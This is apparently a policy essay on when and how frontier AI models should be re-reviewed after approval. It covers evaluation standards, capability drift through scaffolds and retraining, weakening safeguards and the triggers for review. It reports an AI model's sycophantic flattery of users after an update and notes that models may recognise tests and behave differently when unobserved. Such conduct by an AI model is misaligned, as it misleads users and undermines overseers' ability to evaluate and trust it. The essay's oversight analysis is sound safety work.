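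Two groups of relays, which are electrical switches that can flicker when shaken, together contributed 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Replacing them would have required extensive changes to the plant's protection circuits. But operators already had a procedure for clearing the fault so that the emergency generators could start, and counting that procedure brought the contribution below 1.0 × 10⁻⁵.

Staff concluded that no modification was warranted. A board of senior specialists agreed, and a panel of three division directors approved the decision. NRC's *Regulatory Decisionmaking for Reevaluated Flooding and Seismic Hazards* (2016), draft guidance for such panels, had directed them to consider uncertainty, safety margins and layers of protection as well as the risk figures.

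V.C. Summer passed despite missing the screening values by a factor of five. Staff used those values to decide when to look more closely, not as pass marks, and they then did so and published what they found. The cost judgements are a better reason to criticise the review. They relied heavily on the operator, which would have had to pay for the changes, and the published review contains no cost figures for them.

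The NRC limited its finding to the post-Fukushima earthquake request. If the operator wanted to use the same study in another licensing application, the agency would have to review it for that purpose. A reviewer of AI systems could similarly limit a finding, for instance to the version of a model without command-line access.

### How much room "intent" leaves

Review for intent gives reviewers discretion, and under pressure they can decide that almost anything served the purpose. But a reviewer who enforced every line would have made V.C. Summer repeat a peer review with little likely gain in safety. Such a reviewer might also accept an evaluation that follows every line of a method unsuited to the system. Discretion is safer if the applicant records each departure from the method and estimates how much it could have changed the result, and if someone with no stake in the outcome checks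 the estimate.

Suppose the company's engineers gave the model two days for each staged attack instead of three, because another team needed the practice network. The model completed none of the twenty attacks. The third day was meant to give slow attempts time to succeed, so the reviewers should look at the logs. If every attempt had stalled within six hours and the model kept repeating the same failed steps, the missing day probably didn't matter. If the model was still breaking into new machines in four attempts when time ran out, the evaluation missed its purpose, even though the score is the same. The engineers should then rerun at least those four for the full three days.

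### Anthropic's account of its own departures

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out when the company would test its models and which results would call for stronger safeguards. A year later Anthropic replaced that version and, on a web page that records changes to the policy, listed four ways it had fallen short of the original's "full letter" (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that all four posed minimal risk.

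Anthropic (2023) promised to run tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools, and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better techniques. One round of tests finished three days late, and staff used the extra days to improve elicitation. This missed the deadline but served the policy's intent, since a model is unlikely to change much in three days and a better test is worth a short wait.

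The remedy is harder to defend, because Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation and so doubled the time for which an improvement could go unnoticed. A commenter in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that the old rule measured the interval from the end of one round of tests to the end of the next, which is awkward when nobody knows how long the tests will take. Setting a date for starting the tests would have solved that problem without doubling the interval.

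Anthropic had also replaced the tasks in its test of whether a model could act autonomously. The policy defined the threshold as 50% success on the tasks in an appendix, but the appendix described its five tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change. Whether Anthropic broke the letter of the policy by changing them without an amendment depends on which passage takes priority. The company believed the new tasks were a stronger test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. If they were, the change met the policy's intent. An outside reviewer would want evidence, such as the same model's scores on both sets of tasks.

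The missing elicitation was more serious. Some tests did not use chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering, or best-of-N, in which evaluators take the best of several attempts. The policy called for something close to Anthropic's best elicitation, so that the company would not underestimate what someone could do with a stolen model. These tests therefore met neither the policy's wording nor its intent.

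Anthropic's descriptions of this lapse differ. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* says that standard techniques might have produced "slightly better" performance. On its page of policy changes, the company called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. But a member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote in the LessWrong discussion that under-elicitation had been significant, and that the risk of crossing the thresholds was low anyway because the model was far enough from them.

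The employee makes a better argument by admitting that the test was weak and defending only the conclusion. This resembles the NRC's category of work that misses the intent but is acceptable on another basis. However, if the evidence for that distance came from the same weak tests, it was weak too. Anthropic could have checked the evidence by repeating a few of those tests with the missing techniques.

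Under its policy, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the level at which its tests raised an alarm and the level of real concern. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish this buffer. It explained that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques and had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic did not follow the letter of the policy, and nobody could tell whether it had met the intent, because nobody knew how large the buffer was. A reviewer should treat that as a deferred item. Anthropic could have tested at shorter intervals during training until someone worked out how to measure the buffer. Instead, it updated the policy to note the situation.

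Anthropic concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, objected that the new policy was vaguer. For instance, one threshold changed from a 50% score on listed tasks to fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Others in the discussion pointed out that the old policy had been less precise than it looked. But departures from a vaguer policy are harder to identify, so a company may report fewer of them even if its testing hasn't improved. It helps if someone outside the company judges the evidence, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a section on external review.

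### Which AI evaluation methods have official endorsement

Anthropic was judging itself against its own text and had no official method to use instead. As of late 2026, no government or standards organisation appears to have endorsed a particular test as adequate evidence that an advanced general-purpose model is safe. Official bodies have mostly published guidance on how to organise evaluations.

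In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network's ten members include the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan. Members met in Seoul at about the same time and were still discussing open questions about how to evaluate AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). Following best-practice guidance may improve an evaluation, but it doesn't oblige any regulator to accept the result.

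The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a general standard for testing AI in its *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation*. The agency did not expect to recommend specific methods in detail, because AI and the ways of testing it were changing quickly.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models. In its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), it offered its technical reports as a record of emerging practice. EPRI's guidance also began as an industry text. To gain the same standing, the Forum's reports would need a regulator that could dispute them in public, correct them, and state which results it would accept.

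International standards are similarly general. The AI Standards Hub lists a specification on AI quality from the standards organisations ISO and IEC that sets no exact metrics or thresholds because these vary between systems. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3*, a draft on checking AI systems, covers approaches such as simulation and mathematical proof.

The European Union has a legal route to endorsement. The European Commission can ask standards bodies for a harmonised standard and list it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission requested standards for AI in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed the original April 2025 deadline. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. A month later the Commission proposed delaying the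 EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

Those standards cover products such as hiring software, so they would not settle whether a general-purpose model can carry out a cyberattack. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the EU has a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission judged adequate in August 2025. It calls for state-of-the-art evaluations but largely leaves the choice of tests to developers.

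Evaluators have started to set some rules themselves. Several organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard on working conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) reports that, according to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five days to assess the Astra model but that it received only four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment.

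SecureBio's disclosure is more useful than the "None" entries for V.C. Summer, because it gives the size of the departure and at least one consequence. But the NRC could have asked V.C. Summer's operator for more work, whereas SecureBio could not require OpenAI to wait. Outside evaluators mostly depend on the developer's goodwill for access, and some have other ties to the companies they assess. NPR reported that Accenture, which Anthropic chose in September as an evaluator with employee-like access, also helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses.

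### When a method stops measuring

A method can become outdated while its endorsement still stands. The NRC planned for this in its seismic programme. When the industry wanted to replace a ground-motion model from 2004 and 2006, the NRC intended to finish its review by 30 August 2013 if it received complete documentation by the end of June. If staff could not approve the new model by then, plants were to use the old one. The agency also expected operators to consider whether a significant earthquake or new information called for updating the model of earthquake sources.

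Tests of AI can become outdated much faster. In 2024 researchers at Stanford published Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises from professional competitions. The best model they tested solved 17.5% of them without help. In February 2026 Anthropic reported in a system card, its document describing a model's tests, that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all the Cybench exercises it attempted when allowed repeated tries. When models reach or approach a benchmark's maximum score, the benchmark is saturated and can't distinguish a model that only just manages the exercises from one that could do far more.

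When models failed most of the exercises, their low scores supported the claim that they could not carry out serious attacks. High scores don't prove that they can, because a competition exercise is smaller and tidier than a real company's network, but the developer can no longer use the benchmark to rule such attacks out.

Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work.

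Reviewers can see when a benchmark is saturated, but they may not be able to tell from the score that a model recognised the test. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

An endorsement should therefore state its scope and when it expires. The reviewers in the example could endorse the staged attacks for six months, for the model with a command line and a particular set of tools. They could also require evidence that the test still detects the ability, such as by having a skilled human attempt the same attacks. If the human can't complete any of them, a model's score of zero is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Once models start completing most of the attacks, the endorsement should lapse and the command line should stay off until the reviewers accept a harder test.

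## How a model's capabilities change after a review

The company's system passed eight tests, and the results apply to the system as it was at the time. These results can go out of date in five ways, only some of which the company controls.

| What changes | How the evidence goes out of date | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or post-training | The developer retrains the model, sometimes under the same name | Old and new versions on the same tests, with the same setup |
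| Tools, scaffolding, memory or computing time | The same weights get more help with a task | The same version in the configuration customers now use |
| Safeguards | The developer loosens a filter, or attackers learn to get past it | A fixed set of harmful requests, plus new red-team work |
| What users know | Users find abilities or faults that the tests missed | Incident reports and samples of real conversations |
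| Surroundings | More people get access, or each attempt gets cheaper | Number and type of users, price per attempt, abilities of rival models |

Users can discover an ability that the review missed, and prices can fall, without anyone modifying the system. A reviewer who checks again only after a modification would miss both.

### A new version under the same name

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the following year, all under the same name. The April 2025 update made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how that update passed review.

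Each update involved new post-training. In one stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer chooses the signals and their weights. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably increased the sycophancy further. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

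The update had done well in OpenAI's checks. Its results on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' unease.

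OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, feedback and internal monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

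The update changed the model's behaviour more than its abilities, but a new ability could go undetected in the same way. OpenAI had tested many small adjustments separately before combining them, and the sycophancy seems to have come from the combination. It evaluated the combined model, but not for sycophancy. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively, so an outside reviewer might not have known there was anything to check. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates, add tests for sycophancy, and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release.

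Post-training can also add a great deal of ability. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year. Such gains had come largely without larger training runs. The scores come from successive leading models, not versions of a single product, so a typical update will probably add less. Still, a reviewer who watches only for large training runs could miss important updates.

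### The same weights with better tools

A developer can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, by improving the system around it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques for doing this and estimated that most of them improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. The models it studied are long out of date, but researchers have since run more direct comparisons by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold.

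Changing a model's scaffold sometimes has a large effect on its capabilities. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects several examples ("harness" is another word for a scaffold). On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The same weights therefore solved about a fifth more tasks. On a smaller programming benchmark, the largest reported difference between scaffolds for a single model was nearly 48 percentage points.

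In other experiments, the scaffold made little difference to success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared several scaffolds on the same tasks with the same model. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. But the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. A change of scaffold could greatly reduce the tokens needed for each success without changing the success rate, which matters if the task is an attack.

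Small experiments are hard to interpret because the same setup can give different scores when rerun. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of three models in four scaffolds, each on the same 15 customer-service tasks. The model whose score varied most between scaffolds ranged from 40% to 67%, a difference of four tasks. Another model scored 73% on one run and 87% on a rerun with nothing changed, a difference of two tasks. None of the gaps between a model's best and worst scaffold was statistically significant. The best evidence that scaffolds affect scores is that the same one did worst with all three models.

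Evidence is mixed on whether models keep the same ranking when the scaffold changes. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations in which the ranking stayed stable but predictions of the actual scores got worse. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that the ranking's stability depends on the benchmark. On a scale where 1 means that every scaffold gives the same ranking, agreement was 0.85 for a benchmark on reproducing scientific results and 0.15 for one on using websites, though the true value for the second could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58.

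A stable ranking would help a customer choosing between models more than it would help a safety reviewer, because capability thresholds concern what a model can do, not how it compares with rivals. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* also found that scaffolds can change which tasks a model solves without raising the total number it solves. If the company's model completes three staged attacks before and after a change of scaffold, the reviewers should check whether it completed the same three attacks both times.

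More computing time can also improve a fixed model's performance. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) made a model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop and answer. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%. The gain required no retraining, though it was only about two more correct answers out of 30. A customer who pays for longer answers or many attempts may therefore be using a system that the reviewers never tested.

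How reviewers should test for these changes depends on what the approval covers. If it covers one configuration, such as the model with a search engine, they can test that configuration and treat the model with any new tool as a new system. If customers can build their own scaffolds, the reviewers should try several and pay most attention to the highest score on a dangerous task, because an attacker can choose the scaffold that works best.

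### Safeguards that weaken

A developer may loosen a filter because it blocks too many harmless questions, or someone may publish a way to bypass it. Growth in use can also weaken a safeguard whose design hasn't changed. Suppose staff can read 400 suspicious conversations a day and the filters flag 300. If the number of customers quadruples and the filters flag 1,200, staff can read only a third of them.

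Retraining the model for another purpose may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that this could happen even with ordinary, harmless training examples, although deliberately harmful ones had a larger effect. A customer who adapts the model to draft insurance letters might therefore make it less safe without meaning to.

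New scaffolding can have a similar effect. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports how well four models followed a bank's rules of conduct in five setups, with 156 cases for each combination. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the setup included a reviewer to check its work, but 82.1% when it had to search for the rules, which raised the number of mishandled cases from 10 to 28. Another model's results hardly changed. Across all four models, the setups ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1%, and the evidence that the effect differs between models was not conclusive. Even so, a developer that moves its safety rules from the prompt into a searchable document should retest how well the model follows them.

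The company can check whether safeguards have weakened by sending the model the same set of harmful requests after every change. This would catch a filter that someone had loosened by mistake, but it would be less useful against new attacks. Developers train their filters on the attacks they know about, so the old requests may keep failing long after someone has found a better attack. The company therefore also needs a red team that tries new approaches and records how long each success takes, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. If getting past the safeguards took 60 hours in spring and takes six in summer, they have weakened, even if the old requests still fail.

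### What users find that testers missed

Sometimes the system has not changed, and the tests were incomplete from the start. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, testers who hold 2,000 conversations have only a 2% chance of seeing it. Customers who hold a million conversations a week will run into it about ten times a week.

Users also do things testers did not think of. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. An eager-to-please answer about a holiday does little harm, but the same tone could endanger someone who is thinking of stopping their medication. The company's approval for office work has the same weakness, because a permitted use can slowly turn into another without anyone having to file a change request.

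OpenAI noticed its problem within days because the model's tone was obvious to huge numbers of people and many of them disliked it. Dangerous abilities would often be harder to spot through complaints, because a customer who gets real help with a cyberattack has no reason to complain. The company has to look for signs of those abilities itself, for example by sampling conversations and asking security researchers to report what they find. It should then add each discovery to its tests, because otherwise the next version may have the same fault and still pass.

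### Wider access and lower cost

A model can become more dangerous when more people can use it, even if its test scores stay the same. This could happen if a company dropped its identity checks and opened its model to anyone with an email address.

Falling prices are harder to keep out of an approval, because other developers cause most of the fall. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Rates vary widely between tests. One earlier estimate, included in *The Price of Progress* (2025), put the annual fall at 24.5-fold on a set of mathematics problems and about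 threefold on a harder competition.

The 13-fold drop in price is measured across the whole field. A year later, a buyer can usually get the same score for much less, but often from a newer model. The approved model still costs whatever its developer charges, so a reviewer should look up its actual price rather than assume that attacks using it have become 13 times cheaper.

Cheaper models can increase the risk even if they are no more capable. Suppose an attacker can afford 100 attempts at a task, each with a 0.1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent and nobody stops the attacker, the chance that at least one works is about 10%. If an equally capable model costs one-thirteenth as much, the same budget buys 1,300 attempts and the chance rises to about 73%. A company that monitors its own service might well notice 1,300 attempts, but nobody monitors a model that the attacker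 runs at home. Epoch AI has found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several general benchmarks, though the gap may be different for dangerous abilities.

The safety case described earlier limits R₁ − R₀, the risk that the assistant adds to a world without it. As other models get better and cheaper, R₀ rises, so the assistant adds less risk and its approval looks easier to defend, even though the world has become more dangerous. The difference is still the right measure for deciding whether to withdraw this one model. But if every developer uses it, each can correctly say that its own model adds little risk because the others' models are available. Reviewers should therefore record R₀ with a date and report the total risk alongside the difference.

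### How fast new models improve

The most widely cited measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

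p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human time t, and β says how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. If h were 12 hours and β were 1, the model would complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty. It does not say how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

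The journalist Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the model's limit, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest ones. METR has few good tasks of that length. In January 2026 it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it introduced the enlarged set. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were still reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was fast and increasingly hard to measure.

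The trend is steadier than the individual figures. With the enlarged set of tasks, METR estimated that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, against 165 days with the old set. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible kind of systematic error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

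Greater spending does not seem to explain the trend. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted only successes below a given cost relative to human work, it found doubling times of around three months at every limit it tried. Progress may also have sped up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

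If the company's models keep pace with the field, a doubling time of 131 days implies that the horizon will be about 60% longer when the next update is due in three months. With a doubling time of 165 days it would be nearly 50% longer, and with three months it would be twice as long. The approved version's weights do not change, so it improves only if someone gives it better tools or more computing time.

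A model's danger does not necessarily double when its time horizon doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Increasing a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

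Tidy tasks may also make models look more capable than they are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from inside two AI companies to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from benchmarks were more than 30 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, who work much more slowly than people who know the project. A cyberattack falls somewhere between tidy benchmark tasks and these real tasks, because the goal is clear but the attacker has to work in an unfamiliar and untidy network. The reviewers will learn more from the staged attacks than from any general trend.

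### A real change or a better measurement

A model's score can change even if the model stays the same. METR once put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, that estimate rose by 55%, which would make it about three and a half hours. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, and by April Timothy B. Lee was giving GPT-5's horizon as three hours.

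An evaluator who gets better at eliciting models' capabilities will get higher scores from old models as well as new ones. METR, for example, tries a model on a small set of practice tasks before a full evaluation, picks a scaffold that suits it and fixes spurious failures. After the evaluation, it checks whether the model ran out of tokens and whether any of its successes came from cheating.

The company can separate the two effects by testing both versions with both setups. Suppose its engineers build a better scaffold for the staged attacks at about the time the updated model arrives, and get these invented results:

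| | Old test setup | New test setup |
|---|---|---|
| Approved version | 0 of 20 attacks | 4 of 20 attacks |
| Updated version | 1 of 20 attacks | 5 of 20 attacks |

If the engineers had tested the approved version only with the old setup and the updated version only with the new one, they would have seen the score rise from zero to five and blamed the update, although most of the increase came from the scaffold. The approved version could probably have completed some of these attacks all along, so its score of zero was an underestimate. Because the version already on sale has much the same ability as the update, holding back the update would not help, and the command line should stay off for both.

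The difference of one attack between the versions may be due to chance. A model with a 5% chance of completing each attack would complete none of the twenty about 36% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time. The engineers should repeat the runs before concluding whether the update made a difference. Either score could also be misleading if the model recognised the test.

The company can make these comparisons only if it keeps the old version in working order, including its filters, its tools and the practice network. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o in about a day because it still had that version. A company that builds on another firm's model may find that the old version is no longer available, so it should ask about this before relying on the first set of results.

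## Deciding when to review again

The approval in the example ends after ninety days, when the updated model ships, or when someone bypasses the filters, so a date, a modification or an incident can trigger a new review. Developers have also used growth in training compute as a trigger, as well as tests meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. The choice of trigger matters, and so does its timing, because a review that comes too late leaves no time to put protections in place.

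### Dates

A scheduled review happens even if nobody has noticed a change, so it catches slow drift, such as customers finding new uses for the model or rival models getting cheaper. It is bad at catching sudden changes. If an engineer gives the model access to a command line the day after a six-monthly review, nobody has to review it again for almost six months.

Anthropic now relies heavily on a schedule to decide when to review its models again. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Each report covers the models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so its information can be seven months old when the next report comes out.

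Between reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks, either from automating research or from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Because the 30 days start at the determination, if staff take two months to make it, the analysis can appear three months after the model went into use and still comply with the policy.

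OpenAI's calendar trigger is weaker. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian rules, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It skips the update if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exception saves staff from rewriting a report that will soon be obsolete, but if the launch is delayed, the framework sets no new date for the skipped update.

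### Growth in training compute

Tying reviews to computing power lets a developer schedule tests in advance, because it knows roughly how much a training run will use before the run starts. Reviews also come more often when training speeds up, without a change to the rule. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's first policy had a similar rule, based on a fourfold increase.

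This trigger misses changes made without training, including better scaffolds, longer reasoning and weaker filters. It also depends on an estimate of how much more efficient training has become, which is much less certain than a count of operations. In 2026, neither company schedules its reviews this way.

Governments still use compute to decide which models their rules cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice wrote it for about five to 15 developers. In a statement accompanying the final text in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the European Commission to update it and to explore thresholds based on capabilities.

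### Early-warning tests

An early-warning test is triggered at a level of ability below the dangerous one. It can detect a new ability whether it came from training, a scaffold or more computing time, as long as evaluators run the test on the right configuration.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to show when a model might reach one of these levels before the next full assessment. Its evaluators try to test the model with the scaffolding and computing time that people are likely to use. If progress is so fast that the safety margin no longer looks adequate, the company may test more often or adjust the thresholds.

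When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level, and the company draws up a response plan. If they judge the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This can be reasonable, because once a test is saturated, every new model would otherwise trigger the alert. But a company could also move the threshold to avoid delaying a launch. Before accepting the new threshold, reviewers should ask for new evidence that the critical level is still distant, such as results from a harder test.

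In August 2026, OpenAI had to act on an early warning about its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's rules for severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), were last updated in April 2025 and include a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have this ability. The company added monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work on the model, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

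OpenAI was right not to wait for confirmation. Waiting would have left a model that turned out to be dangerous under weaker protections for more than three weeks, while taking precautions early risked only losing some research time if the further tests cleared Astra.

An early-warning test can't detect an ability that nobody thought to test for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Several companies have since revised their frameworks.

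### Modifications

A modification trigger catches changes when the developer can most easily postpone them, but it relies on the developer to recognise which changes are important. Google DeepMind checks new versions of a model after each round of post-training, using information such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may also run short versions of its early-warning tests. A new full assessment is due if the model has meaningfully improved and the improvement could materially undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks.

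General benchmarks are an easy first screen, but the sycophantic GPT-4o update did well on such tests. A modification trigger misses changes that customers make, such as a new scaffold, unless customers are required to report them.

Wider access can count as a modification even when the weights stay the same. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from isolated research environments to use by its employees, and another before public release. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at first, and more on the model's behaviour once people can use it widely. Evidence good enough for one stage may therefore be too weak for the next.

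### Incidents

Developers can review a system again after an incident, which can reveal a fault that every test missed. But this trigger works only after something has gone wrong, and only if someone detects and reports it. It is more useful if developers also count near misses, such as an attack that failed only because someone happened to be reading the logs.

OpenAI had a serious incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later wrote that the incident showed why isolated test environments alone are not enough to contain highly capable models. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The incident and the warning about Astra led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended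 to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI has since built a faster version of the trigger. Automated monitors watch models that use tools, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This is a good default because the model stops when staff are in doubt, but it takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates the amount at roughly 20% of what it uses to run the monitored models.

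### Update duties in the EU and California

The EU and California both require large developers to revisit their safety evidence, but they differ in what the developer must redo. The EU's rules are in its voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's are in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

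| Occasion | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new model | Full risk assessment and a report to the EU's AI Office | Public transparency report |
| Change to a released model | New assessment if the change materially undermines the case that the risk is acceptable | New transparency report if the developer has substantially modified the model |
| Regular date for each model | Updated report every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | None for released models; summaries of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
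| Regular date for the company's framework | At least every 12 months | At least every 12 months |
| Serious incident | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

Developers that sign the European code also choose trigger points for lighter tests. They can define these by time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, computing time per answer, or the tools a model can use. If the lighter tests, monitoring or incidents suggest a problem, the developer examines the model more thoroughly. It doesn't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still hold, so frequent reviews don't all have to be large. METR (2025) drafted a sample framework for the code that includes trigger points for both light and full evaluations.

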